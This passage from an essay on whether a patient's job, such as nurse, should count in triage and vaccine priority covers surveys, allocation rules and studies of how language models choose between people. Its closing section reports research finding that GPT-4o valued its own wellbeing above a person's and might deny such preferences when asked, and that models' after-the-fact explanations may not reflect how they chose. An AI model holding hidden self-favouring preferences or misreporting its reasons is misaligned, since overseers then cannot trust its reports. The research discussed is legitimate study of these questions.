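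Stanford did have a reason to count age, though. Suppose a 68-year-old doctor who works from home has a 1% chance of catching the virus while she waits for a vaccine and a 2% chance of dying if she does. A 29-year-old resident has a 15% chance of catching it and a 0.02% chance of dying if infected. With these invented numbers, the doctor is several times more likely to die, even though she rarely leaves the house. The resident still comes first because of the effect on patients. If each infected resident leads to an average of 0.014 deaths among other people, the threshold in the earlier vaccine example, the resident's dose does about ten times as much good. Stanford had promised to rank people by their role in caring for the sickest patients, but its score mostly measured other things, and none of the age and job variables measured the effect on patients.

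A trial run would have exposed the problem, and counting the residents among the first 5,000 names would have taken minutes. Andrew Beam, an AI researcher quoted by Ross and Brodwin, suggested asking staff to enter their age, job and level of training, then checking who ranked highest.

Other hospitals managed with simpler rules. The University of California, San Francisco put everyone who worked in its COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, into one group, and at least one of its surgeons got her early appointment by lottery. Just over half of the first 896 people it vaccinated were nurses and residents. Kaiser Permanente, which runs 21 medical centres in the region, never considered an algorithm. The university's rule worked better because it was based on where people were actually working, and a computer could have applied it too.

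### Checking a patient's job

Stanford at least knew who its employees were, but a hospital with a ventilator to allocate may know nothing about a patient's work. Chen and colleagues point out that critically ill people usually go to the nearest hospital, which may not be the one where they work. If a nurse arrives unconscious and without her badge, staff can't tell that she is a nurse, and her family may not be allowed in to tell them. Asking about her job also takes time that a triage team doesn't have.

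Checking where a nurse caught the virus is harder still. Chen and colleagues cite CDC data on infected health workers who knew that they had recently been in contact with a confirmed case. Of these, 40% reported contact only at home or in the community, so a hospital can't assume that a sick nurse caught the virus from a patient. The figure leaves out infected health workers who knew of no contact, so it doesn't show what share of all infected health workers caught the virus outside work.

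If a nurse gets priority because she will soon be treating patients again, it doesn't matter where she was infected. If she gets priority as compensation for an infection she caught at work, the hospital needs to know where she was infected, and it usually can't find out. A rule that rewards her for accepting the risk, whether or not the risk caused her illness, is much easier to apply.

Checks also tend to favour professionals. A hospital can look up a doctor or nurse in a public register of licences, but there is no such register for cleaners or bus drivers. Employers can supply lists, as hospitals in North Carolina did for vaccines, but in December 2020 Claims Journal (2020) could not establish whether companies outside health care there could do the same. An employer's list will also miss food bank volunteers, people who have just lost their jobs, and anyone who looks after a disabled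 relative without pay. Requiring more proof will therefore shift priority further towards people in formal, well-documented jobs.

### False claims and guesses

An AI assistant that deals with people by chat is less able than a hospital to check their roles, because it may have only their word for what they do. Suppose 1,000 people, 100 of them nurses, ask it for 100 early vaccine appointments, and it draws lots among those who say they are nurses. If 5% of the others lie, there are 45 false claims and 100 true ones, and nurses get about 69 of the appointments. If 20% lie, there are 180 false claims, and nurses get about 36, which is still more than the 10 they would get in a lottery open to everyone. But honest people who are not nurses get nothing, while a liar has a 69% chance of an appointment in the first case and a 36% chance in the second, so lying helps a person most when few others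 do it.

People sometimes hide the truth to get a scarce dose. Government Technology describes a nurse on a San Francisco COVID-19 unit who hid her serious allergic reactions to nuts because she feared losing her place. She was entitled to priority and was risking her own health. Someone who falsely claims to be a nurse takes no such risk, and a chatbot can't see who is typing.

The assistant could infer a person's job from the way they write instead of asking, but this would probably be worse. It could easily recognise a doctor who describes her symptoms in clinical terms, but not a hospital cleaner writing in her second language, who may spend more time in infected rooms. Suppose it recognises 90 out of 100 doctors as hospital staff but only 30 out of 100 cleaners. A rule meant to treat the two jobs equally would then give doctors priority three times as often. Names and addresses could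 have a similar effect, since they also correlate with people's jobs.

Software can be biased by race even when nobody enters a patient's race. A 2019 study by Obermeyer's team, described in Government Technology, examined software that many hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The software used past health care spending to estimate how sick people were. Less had been spent on Black patients, so it rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Education and vocabulary could mislead a model about people's jobs in the same way. It is safer to count a role only when someone has confirmed it, and otherwise to treat it as unknown.

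### Reserved shares

The economists Pathak, Sönmez, Ünver and Yenmez have proposed dividing the supply into shares, some open to everyone and others reserved for particular groups, with people ranked within each share. This limits how much any group can gain from its priority and how much harm a bad definition can do. If the list of essential workers is too long, or many people falsely claim to be on it, the effect falls mostly on the workers, because more people compete for their reserved share.

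Suppose a hospital has eight courses of a drug and twelve patients, ranked 1 to 12 by medical priority. Patients 1, 4, 7 and 10 are essential workers. Patients 3, 9, 10 and 12 live in poor neighbourhoods, so patient 10 belongs to both groups. The hospital sets aside two courses for workers and two for people from poor neighbourhoods, and leaves four open to all patients.

| How the hospital fills the places | Patients treated | Workers treated | Treated from poor neighbourhoods |
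|---|---|---|---|
| Medical priority only | 1 to 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Reserved courses first, then open ones | 1 to 7, and 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Open courses first, then reserved ones | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9, 10, 12 | 4 | 4 |

The order in which the hospital fills the shares determines whether the reserve helps workers. If it fills the workers' share first, the two reserved courses go to patients 1 and 4, who would have got them anyway, so workers get no extra courses. If it fills the open share first, patients 1 and 4 take open courses and the reserved ones go to patients 7 and 10. Patients 5 and 6 then miss out despite their higher medical priority.

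In the bottom row, the hospital fills the workers' share before the neighbourhood share. If it fills the neighbourhood share first, patient 10 takes a neighbourhood course, only one worker is left for the workers' share, and the spare course goes to patient 5 instead of patient 12. A hospital that announced only the size of each share could still decide who gets treated by choosing the order, so it needs to publish the order too.

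Someone also has to choose the size of the reserved shares. Wang objects to a proposed lottery that raises the chances of people from disadvantaged communities by 25%, and asks why it should not be 30% or 80%. The same question applies to reserving two courses out of eight. But a committee can at least see what its choice means before deciding, which is harder with priority points. Shares are little use when there is one ventilator and two patients. A hospital could reserve every fifth machine that becomes free, but then the nurse's chances would depend on when she arrived.

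### Addresses, definitions and appeals

If the aim is to reach disadvantaged people, an address is often a better guide than a job. Area indexes such as the CDC's Social Vulnerability Index rate neighbourhoods by poverty, housing and similar measures, so they also cover retired people, carers and the unemployed. Parker and colleagues note that the documents people use to prove their age can often show where they live too. The US National Academies recommended reserving 10% of vaccines for vulnerable areas, but the CDC's vaccine committee left this out. Parker and colleagues report that three-quarters of the deaths in the least vaccinated quarter of Chicago during two later waves would not have happened if it had matched the vaccination rate of the most vaccinated quarter.

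Indexes of disadvantage can also misdirect help. The ACLU of Southern California objected that California ranked whole ZIP codes instead of smaller census tracts. A poor neighbourhood that shares a ZIP code with rich ones can lose its extra doses because the ZIP code is well off on average. A well-paid lawyer who lives in a poor area also benefits. Still, when an index is used to account for disadvantage, the list of essential jobs doesn't need to, and it can again be a short list of people whose absence would harm others.

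That list should describe what people do and where, instead of naming job titles. "Worked at least ten shifts last month on a ward with infected patients" covers the nurse, the cleaner and the trainee doctor, and leaves out the senior doctor at home. A hospital can check this against staff rosters. *Factors Associated With COVID-19 Vaccine Receipt by Health Care Personnel* describes an academic hospital that ranked staff in much this way, by their likely exposure during care, the time they spent with patients and their contact with the most vulnerable. Publishing such a definition before a shortage would give people time to challenge it, although lobbyists would have the same opportunity.

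Stanford's residents won their case within a day, but they were doctors whom the hospital badly needed, and reporters were watching. A contract cleaner with a wrong score would probably have waited longer. An AI system that counts roles needs a formal appeal process in which people can correct both their recorded job and the arithmetic, and a human reviewer can change the result. There is usually time for this with vaccines or housing, but a patient who needs a ventilator within the hour can't wait. A hospital that wants to count roles would therefore have to register people before they fall ill, with charities vouching for volunteers and doctors for carers.

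## What the public accepts

Patients' families might reject a hospital's priority rule even if the hospital defined the qualifying jobs carefully and checked them against its rosters. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in many countries asked people who should get a ventilator or an early vaccine. Most respondents would favour a nurse who treated COVID-19 patients. Support for other workers was weaker and depended a good deal on how the researchers asked the question.

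### Surveys about ventilators

Calderon Ramirez and colleagues found 20 studies that had consulted the public about tie-breakers for intensive care. Twelve of these dealt with priority for health workers. In six studies participants gave gratitude as a reason for the priority, and in six they cited the other patients these workers might save. In three, participants would not extend the priority to staff who had no contact with infected patients.

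One British survey used a case similar to that of the nurse and the bookkeeper. *Which factors should be included in triage?* (Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, 2020) asked 763 people to imagine that they were intensive care doctors with one ventilator and two patients. They could pick a patient or toss a coin. When one patient worked in a hospital and the other did a non-essential job from home, 63% picked the hospital worker and 33% tossed a coin. When one patient had three young children and the other had no dependents, 80% picked the parent.

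The two patients were alike in every other way, so these answers support using a role only as a tie-breaker. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't show how much weight people would give each factor. The University of Pittsburgh's priority point needs more support than this, because it can move a nurse ahead of a patient with a better chance of survival.

Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) ran two more surveys in the United Kingdom for *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* In the first, 525 people listed five features of a patient that doctors should consider and five that it would be wrong to consider. Only 9% wrote that being a health worker should count, while 36% mentioned dependents. In the second, 505 other people rated each of 30 listed features from −3 (strongly against the patient) to +3 (strongly in favour). Being a health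 professional who had caught the virus from COVID-19 patients was rated in the patient's favour by 67%. For a health professional who did not work with such patients, 45% gave a favourable rating and 53% were neutral.

Most of the same people were neutral about social worth. At least 60% were neutral about a patient's past or future contributions to society, and more than three-quarters were neutral about politicians and celebrities. But the COVID-19 health worker was described as both having a useful job and catching the infection at work, so we can't tell support for instrumental value from support for reciprocity.

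Abbasi-Kangevari, Arshi and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap between front-line and other medical staff when they surveyed 2,043 adults in Iran for *Public Opinion on Priorities Toward Fair Allocation of Ventilators During COVID-19 Pandemic*. About 75% would give high or very high priority to doctors and nurses who treated COVID-19 patients, compared with about 29% for other doctors and nurses. The researchers recruited respondents, whose average age was 31, through social networks, so the survey provides little evidence about older Iranians' views.

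Health workers made up 13% of the Iranian sample, and they rated doctors and nurses outside COVID-19 care higher than other respondents did, which fits Chen and colleagues' worry about a conflict of interest. Of all respondents, 57% favoured researchers of Nobel standing, a preference closer to the Seattle committee's reasoning than to an argument about saving patients.

### What people concluded after discussion

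A survey records a quick answer from someone who may never have thought about triage, while people in a deliberation learn about the problem and then argue about it.

*Developing a Thai national critical care allocation guideline during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Marshall, Archer and colleagues, 2021) describes how a technical team consulted 21 invited people on a draft guideline. The draft ranked patients by prognosis, then by the years of life that treatment could save, and then by social usefulness, which would have favoured health and social service workers. Ten of those consulted were doctors, medical lawyers and an epidemiologist, and the other 11 included four religious leaders and three representatives of civil society groups. Researchers often cite Thailand as a place where the public rejected social usefulness as a criterion after deliberating, but the paper describes a narrower exercise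 than that.

Many of them thought usefulness was well justified in principle, but they rejected it because they saw no feasible way to compare people, expected arbitrary decisions and feared the public would stop trusting doctors. Participants from the Buddhist and Muslim communities added that every person has an intrinsic value that nobody can compare with another's. Marshall and colleagues say they had no time for a full public consultation, so the episode is better evidence of what Thai experts and community leaders thought the public would tolerate than of what the public thought.

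For *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens on the tiebreaker* (2024), Calderon Ramirez, Farmer and colleagues brought together 47 Canadians online in 2022, none of whom worked in health care. The participants spent a day learning about triage from experts and, a week later, four hours discussing tie-breakers. They most liked giving priority to younger patients, who have lived through fewer of life's stages, and least liked judging people's social value.

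Priority for the most exposed health workers came in between. Participants moderately accepted it as a way to save more patients, but few accepted it as a way to thank the workers. One person from Ontario admitted that a health worker might never save anyone again, but still wanted to take the chance because "we're already short on nurses and doctors". One from Quebec thought health workers had chosen the job and nobody owed them a better score for it. Another thought the multiplier effect was just social value under a different name.

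These views fit poorly with the Pittsburgh rule of 2021, which relies on reciprocity, the reason the Canadians found less convincing. They would be consistent with a tie-breaker favoring a nurse who might soon be back at work. Several participants also became more favorable to lotteries as they thought about them, and one who had been "completely against it" a week earlier now thought a lottery would be fairest. Most still wanted a lottery only as a last resort. Since the nurse and the bookkeeper are both 45, age would not separate them, and this group would probably have considered the nurse's usefulness before drawing lots.

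Forty-seven people can't represent the views of two provinces, and other groups have disagreed with them. Calderon Ramirez and colleagues cite another North American deliberation in which patients, out of gratitude, supported priority for exposed health workers. The participating health professionals opposed giving their own colleagues priority, so self-interest doesn't always shape people's views in the way critics expect.

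### Surveys about vaccines

Surveys about vaccines found even stronger support for giving health workers priority. *US Adults' Preferences for Public Allocation of a Vaccine for Coronavirus Disease* (Gollust, Saloner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,007 Americans in April 2020, asking them to give each of eight groups high, medium or low priority. For medical staff working with COVID-19 patients, 91.6% chose high priority, and 72.0% did so for essential workers who deal with the public, such as grocery clerks and postal workers.

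But respondents could rate as many groups as they liked a high priority, and 17.7% gave that rating to all eight. The percentages for the eight groups add up to an average of about 5.3 high ratings per person, so we can learn little from these ratings about who respondents think should wait.

*Public Perspectives on COVID-19 Vaccine Prioritization* (Persad, Emanuel and colleagues, 2021) reports two American surveys from September 2020 that limited respondents to choosing their top four groups for vaccination. In a Gallup survey of 2,730 people, 93.6% included health workers when choosing from nine groups. In a survey of 2,005 people for the COVID Collaborative, a group of policy experts, 80.0% included them when choosing from 14. So the support that Gollust and colleagues found for medical staff was real, even though their question tested it poorly.

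Support for other workers was much weaker. In the Gallup survey, 47.1% of respondents put non-health essential workers in their top four of nine groups, compared with the 44% expected if they had chosen at random. The COVID Collaborative survey listed several jobs separately, and only 14.4% chose grocery workers, compared with 29% expected by chance.

Yet 85.9% of the same respondents said they would be happy for grocery workers to get the vaccine before them, though 60.8% would also have waited behind healthy people aged 30 to 65. Persad and colleagues conclude that the public agreed with the high-priority groups in the National Academies' plan. This is right for health workers, but people seem not to have minded priority for grocery workers rather than to have been asking for it.

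A larger experiment, reported in *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities* (Duch, Roope and colleagues, 2021), found broader support for prioritizing workers. The researchers showed 15,536 adults eight pairs of imaginary people and asked who in each pair should get the vaccine. The imaginary people's occupation, age, income, risk of dying, and risk of catching the virus and passing it on varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed a person's chance of being chosen.

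A key worker's chance was about 20 percentage points higher than that of someone who had no job or who could do a non-key job from home. A high risk of dying added about 15 points compared with a low one, and being over 65 rather than under 26 added about 10. These averages depend on which categories the researchers compared, but they suggest that respondents gave a key job at least as much weight as a high risk of death. The effect of occupation was nearly identical in all 13 countries, although the samples in India and Uganda were mostly urban.

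If respondents had set the order for vaccination in Britain, they might well have put police officers and shop workers ahead of some people at greater medical risk. But unlike the vaccine committee, which prioritized people by age, they did not have to consider whether sorting people by job would cause delays.

These surveys covered only vaccines, and there is some evidence that people allocate ventilators differently. Kappes, Zohny and colleagues studied this in *Race and resource allocation* (2022), using race instead of occupation. They reminded 2,580 British and American adults that COVID-19 had killed members of racial minorities at higher rates, then had half of them allocate ventilators and half allocate vaccines. When a white person and a person from a minority had equal medical prospects, 14.8% gave the ventilator to the minority patient and most tossed a coin, while 43.6% gave the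 minority patient the vaccine.

This result concerns race rather than social role, but it resembles the distinction that planners in New York, Minnesota and Maryland made between vaccines and ventilators. It also counts against one of Pittsburgh's reasons for its priority point, narrowing the racial gap in deaths, because few respondents wanted to do that by choosing who got a ventilator.

### How the question changes the answer

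The table lists the main results. People did a different task in each row, so the percentages don't measure a single underlying opinion.

| Resource | What respondents did | In favour of health workers | In favour of other essential workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Named features themselves (Chan and colleagues) | 9% | No separate figure |
| Ventilator | Rated features on a list (Chan and colleagues) | 67% if infected by COVID-19 patients | Not on the list |
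| Ventilator | Picked one of two patients or a coin toss (Wilkinson and colleagues) | 63% | No such scenario |
| Vaccine | Rated eight groups, with no limit (Gollust and colleagues) | 92% | 72% |
| Vaccine | Picked four of nine groups (Persad and colleagues) | 94% | 47% |
| Vaccine | Picked four of 14 groups (Persad and colleagues) | 80% | 14% for grocery workers |
| Vaccine | Said whom they would wait behind (Persad and colleagues) | 97% | 86% for grocery workers |

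An open question mainly measures what comes to mind. Only 3% of Chan and colleagues' first group mentioned pregnancy, but 86% of the second group counted it in a patient's favour when they saw it on the list. The 9% for health workers therefore does not show that the other 91% were opposed. A list has the opposite fault, since it prompts people to approve of things they would never have raised.

A rating scale also lets people avoid a hard choice. In Chan and colleagues' survey, 20% said that a moderate or severe disability should count against a patient, and 37% said it should count in the patient's favour. When Wilkinson and colleagues made people choose between a patient with a profound learning disability and one with no disability, 74% chose the patient without one. The surveys asked about different disabilities, but Chan and colleagues suspect that some of their neutral respondents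 would have decided against the disabled patient if forced to choose.

People also react differently to a general principle than to a particular case, such as giving priority to a nurse. In *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Buckwalter and Peterson (2020) asked 1,868 Americans about general policies. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the respondents disagreed with ranking patients by social importance. That phrase may have made them think of executives and senators. If so, they could have opposed the policy and still favoured the nurse without contradicting themselves.

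An older Swiss survey is harder to reconcile with support for her. In *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016) asked about donor organs, joint replacements and hospital beds in an epidemic. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, respondents thought instrumental value and reciprocity were both very unfair criteria. They answered in 2013 and 2014, before they had seen hospitals run short of nurses.

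Some results hold across question formats. In *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries*, Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) had people rank groups and choose between individuals. Both methods put health workers and people with medical conditions near the front in Brazil, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States. It seems safe to say that most people would vaccinate nurses early, but it is less clear where they would place bus drivers.

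### Attitudes to machines

The largest survey of who a machine should save is the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018. In an online game, people chose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, a later analysis, reports 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories.

The characters included doctors, executives, homeless people and criminals. Players spared doctors and executives more often than homeless people, though they cared more about saving the larger group and the young. An emergency doctor might go on to save patients, but an executive is unlikely to. Preferring executives to homeless people therefore looks like a judgement of social worth, which the British respondents had mostly refused to make about celebrities and politicians.

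The Moral Machine game may have encouraged that judgement. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes how players had to choose which group would die, and they could not leave the choice to chance. When Wilkinson and colleagues offered a coin toss between a white British patient and a Black Caribbean one, 66% chose the toss. Some Moral Machine players may similarly have thought status irrelevant but had no way to record it. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* leaves out social status and doctors for a different reason. The ethical theories it compares don't distinguish people on those grounds.

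People may also hold a machine to a stricter standard than a person. In two experiments in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants judged crashes in which a human driver or an autonomous vehicle sacrificed someone, and they rated the human driver's action as morally better. Making the vehicle seem more human narrowed the gap. If this carries over to hospitals, some of the 63% who would themselves pick the health worker might object to software that made the same choice.

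None of these studies tested whether people would accept an AI system that takes a patient's job into account. In the ventilator surveys, respondents either took a doctor's place or said what a doctor should consider, while the Moral Machine was about cars. An inexpensive survey could test this directly. Researchers could give everyone Wilkinson and colleagues' scenario, tell half of them that a doctor had chosen the nurse and the other half that software had, and compare how many people in each group accepted the decision.

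### What public support can justify

Wilkinson and colleagues give two reasons to listen to the public. Doing so supports democratic legitimacy, and public views can contribute to reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. But they add that the public may misunderstand the facts, and that there may be strong ethical arguments against something most people want.

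In the same surveys, more people chose the patient without a learning disability (74%) than chose the health worker (63%). In Chan and colleagues' list, a past violent crime counted against a patient more than any other factor, including a low chance of survival. British citizenship counted in a patient's favour for 41% of respondents, and about a third of the Iranian respondents would give Iranians high or very high priority.

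Vaccine surveys also found a preference for compatriots. Munzert and colleagues found that people in all five countries considered citizens more deserving than non-citizens. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* reports that 67% of Americans in April 2021 wanted enough doses for their own country even if people in developing countries had to wait longer. But in an experiment in *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South*, respondents in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden favoured a candidate from a poorer country when other things were equal, while Germans favoured one from their own country.

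A hospital that cites the 63% to justify favouring nurses has no good answer to someone who cites the 74%. It can reply that discriminating against disabled people is wrong however many people approve, but then it has accepted that majority approval doesn't make a criterion permissible. It would have to justify favouring nurses by the same standard it used to reject discrimination against disabled people.

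Cordeiro-Rodrigues (2022), in *Operative public values as a tool for healthcare decisions*, is more willing to let public values guide triage. The paper defends social value as a criterion, partly by arguing that the usual objections to it also apply to clinical criteria. Even if they do, someone still has to decide which public values to admit, and survey results can't settle that question.

Persad and colleagues suggest a more modest use of public opinion: helping to choose between groups that have equally good ethical claims. Using a job to break a tie suits this approach fairly well, because there are respectable arguments for and against it, and a community that heard them could reasonably decide either way. The bookkeeper would at least have the consolation of having had the same say in the rule as the nurse, which he would not have if the majority had simply voted that his life mattered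 less.

Courts and parliaments can rule out criteria before the public chooses, including popular ones. In *Allokation knapper medizinischer Ressourcen auf COVID-19-PatientInnen*, Schmidt and Kriwy (2021) asked 181 Germans without medical training to judge 1,802 invented cases. The participants favoured patients who worked in hospitals. Germany's parliament ruled out that preference in its 2022 triage law, although the law's purpose was to protect disabled people, whom a majority might well have failed to protect.

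A planner has good reason to discount a preference that comes from prejudice. Kappes and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire designed to detect covert racism, and those who scored higher were less willing to give weight to minority status. A preference that comes from a factual mistake deserves similar caution. People who pick the nurse because they expect her back on the ward in a fortnight have not agreed to pick her if she will be away for six months. The Canadian participants knew that her return was uncertain, so their moderate support is probably a better guide for a hospital than the 63% from a short online question.

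*Goodness behind a wheel* describes proposals to set the ethics of self-driving cars by combining ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement. In triage, experts could estimate how soon health workers would return to work and how much their absence would harm patients. The public could then say whether that is enough to break a tie in the workers' favour.

Training a system on survey answers would be much cruder, because it would also learn preferences that few people would defend. If software added up the average ratings from Chan and colleagues' list, a patient would gain 0.84 for being a health professional outside COVID-19 care and 0.83 for being a British citizen. A foreign nurse from the children's ward would then score almost the same as a British bookkeeper.

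## How AI models choose between people with different roles

A language model can weigh people by role without being trained on survey answers. If asked whether to save a nurse or a bookkeeper, it will usually pick one. Researchers have now given models hundreds of thousands of such choices, but few compared people by job. Most compared them by blame, age, dependents, nationality, sex or race, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model would weigh roles.

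### Doctors, executives, criminals and homeless people

The most direct test uses the format of the Moral Machine, the online game about self-driving cars. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups, and the model must choose which to save. Each group had one to five members, who varied in age, sex, fitness and social status (doctor, executive, criminal or homeless person). The researchers collected 425,600 responses from dozens of models.

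Earlier researchers, including Kazuhiro Takemoto, had studied which characters the models saved. Samway and colleagues studied the models' reasons, which were sorted into 16 types. Eight are consequentialist, meaning they are based on an action's results, such as saving more lives, saving the person with more dependents, or saving whoever will contribute most to society. The other eight are deontological, meaning they are based on rules and duties, such as treating everyone as equal, choosing at random, or protecting the vulnerable. Another AI model labeled the reasons, and its labels mostly matched those of two graduate students who checked a small sample by hand.

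These types blur some distinctions that matter in the nurse's case. "Future contribution" covers anything a person might do for society, so it includes social worth as well as instrumental value. The researchers also class rewarding past contributions as consequentialist, although society owes reciprocity whatever the consequences.

In one dilemma, the model chose to save five male doctors over five homeless people. It wrote that the homeless people's lives were "equally valuable", but that doctors have "specialized training and skills that directly benefit society" and are hard to replace. This resembles the multiplier argument. But the dilemma mentioned no epidemic or shortage of doctors, so colleagues could presumably have taken over their patients if they had died. Without an estimate of how many lives the doctors would go on to save, the answer is closer to a judgement of social worth.

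In other answers, models saved the people with lower social status. Choosing between two homeless people and two executives, a model found no good reason to consider status and favored a coin toss. It couldn't toss a coin, so it saved the homeless people because they might find it harder to get the care they needed to recover. Choosing between five men and five homeless people, a model leaned towards the group with "higher social standing" but then saved the homeless people, contradicting its own reasoning. Samway and colleagues published these answers to illustrate their categories, so the examples don't show how often models save doctors.

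The researchers told the models either to reason before choosing or to choose first and explain afterwards. They then subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones. In the dilemmas about social status, the difference was −0.042 when the models reasoned first and 0.103 when they explained afterwards, which means about 48% of the reasons were consequentialist before a decision and about 55% after one. Across all the dilemmas, the difference was 0.052 before a decision and 0.230 after one.

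The order of reasoning and choosing also affected the choices. In the social status dilemmas, models scored 0.77 when they reasoned first and 0.63 when they chose first, on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group. Samway and colleagues suspect that a model that answers immediately relies more on associations from its training data and then constructs a justification. If they are right, a hospital that asks its software to explain a ranking after producing it may get an argument about benefit to society that had little to do with how the software ranked the patients.

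More capable models relied more on rules such as equality when the two groups were the same size, and more on outcomes when the sizes differed. The nurse and the bookkeeper are each a group of one, which suggests that a more capable model would treat them as equals. But a model that predicted the nurse would save three other people might treat the choice as four lives against one.

### Blame and dependents

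The best recent medical evidence is about patients who may have contributed to their own illness. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In the main scenario, two patients, A and B, need the same kidney. They are alike except that B used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke. B has since stopped, and the doctor expects both patients to do equally well after a transplant. The model can choose A, B or a random decision.

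The models blamed B for the behaviour about as much as people did in an earlier study. On a five-point scale of responsibility, in a similar set of scenarios, the models averaged 4.43 and the people 4.42. But people gave the kidney to A 67.6% of the time, while the models decided randomly 82.6% of the time. The models also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9 for people.

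Hosseini and colleagues then examined the written reasoning of five configurations. In 279 answers, a model rated B as highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of these, it acknowledged B's responsibility but set it aside for reasons of fairness. The stronger configurations chose at random in 98% of trials and the lighter ones in 72%. But Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to B about a fifth of the time.

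Hosseini and colleagues tested blame in this study and list social role among the factors they did not examine. A model that does not penalise a smoker might also not reward a nurse for the risks she has taken, since blame and reciprocity both depend on past conduct. It might still favour her if she would soon be treating other patients. Researchers could test this by replacing the smoking in the scenario with a job and running three versions: one in which the nurse will be back on the ward in a fortnight, one in which she will never work again, and one that doesn't mention her return. A model that favoured her only in the first version would be responding to instrumental value.

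An earlier kidney study, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), comes a little closer to social role because it includes dependents. It gave nine models choices that people had already made in other experiments. In one set of 14 choices, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependent family members. The models mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but not about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more when nothing else differed, but disagreed with people when age or drinking differed too. In the British survey about ventilators, by contrast, most respondents picked the parent of three.

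Another set of choices included the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant. Models gave more weight than people did to these hours and to the years of life gained, and less to how long a patient had waited. Counting working hours is closer to measuring social worth than instrumental value, because an hour of bookkeeping counts as much as an hour of intensive care. It would also disadvantage retired people and anyone who looks after a relative without pay.

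The models in the earlier study almost never tossed a coin when they had the option, unlike those in the later study. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" made little difference. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, who worked on both studies, think this is because patients in the earlier study differed in ways that people commonly accept as relevant, such as age. In the later study, patients differed only in a way that the models declined to use. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models, with only Llama 3.3 70B appearing in both.

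If their explanation is right, the nurse's chances depend on whether a model treats her job like a patient's age, which it uses in choosing, or like smoking, which it usually doesn't. Neither study settles which way models treat jobs.

Developers can change such preferences fairly easily. Dickerson and colleagues trained small models on 3,960 human choices, and the best model's accuracy at predicting people's decisions rose from 58% to 77%. When the training data included cases where people chose to toss a coin, the models learned to toss coins too. But more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, so the models had learned that people are sometimes undecided but not which cases make them so.

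### Equality and disagreement in clinical dilemmas

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) studied broader medical dilemmas in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*. They gave 11 models 208 rare-disease cases, each with two defensible actions that served different values, such as respecting a family's wishes or sharing resources fairly. When justice was one of the two values, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, more often than any other value. Most of those choices served what the researchers call equality, which might suggest that models favour equal treatment.

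However, Zhao and colleagues use "equality" in an unusual sense, to mean considering whether an expensive treatment takes too large a share of a limited budget. A model could therefore choose equality by denying one child a drug that costs $2 million a year. That choice wouldn't show that the model would give a nurse and a bookkeeper the same chance of a ventilator.

The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. Among the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as deference to authority. But they identified the decision-maker from the text of each finished case, rather than changing only the decision-maker within the same case. Committees tend to decide cases about budgets, while patients decide cases about their own treatment,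 so the difference may come from what the cases are about.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 25 American physicians on 50 dilemmas. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option was chosen by more than 70% of the physicians. Each model answered every dilemma ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas. How much a model's answers varied was almost unrelated to how much the physicians disagreed.

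Chandak and colleagues also found that models often acknowledged the values on both sides before making their usual choice. A model could therefore discuss the nurse and the bookkeeper evenhandedly and still pick the nurse every time, and a reader who saw only one answer could not detect that pattern.

### Exchange rates between lives

Choices between pairs can also show how much more a model values one group than another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two short descriptions of the world and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the order reversed. They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that this formula matched the model's answers as closely as possible:

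P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the gap is 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model is expected to choose x about 84% of the time.

To compare groups of people, the researchers varied the number N in each group and fitted a curve for each group X:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of one person in the group, and a measures how much the number of people matters. Because the curve is logarithmic, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. The exchange rate is the number of people in the second group whose utility equals that of one person in the first. If a is the same for both groups, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a).

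By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. The same method could produce an exchange rate between nurses and bookkeepers.

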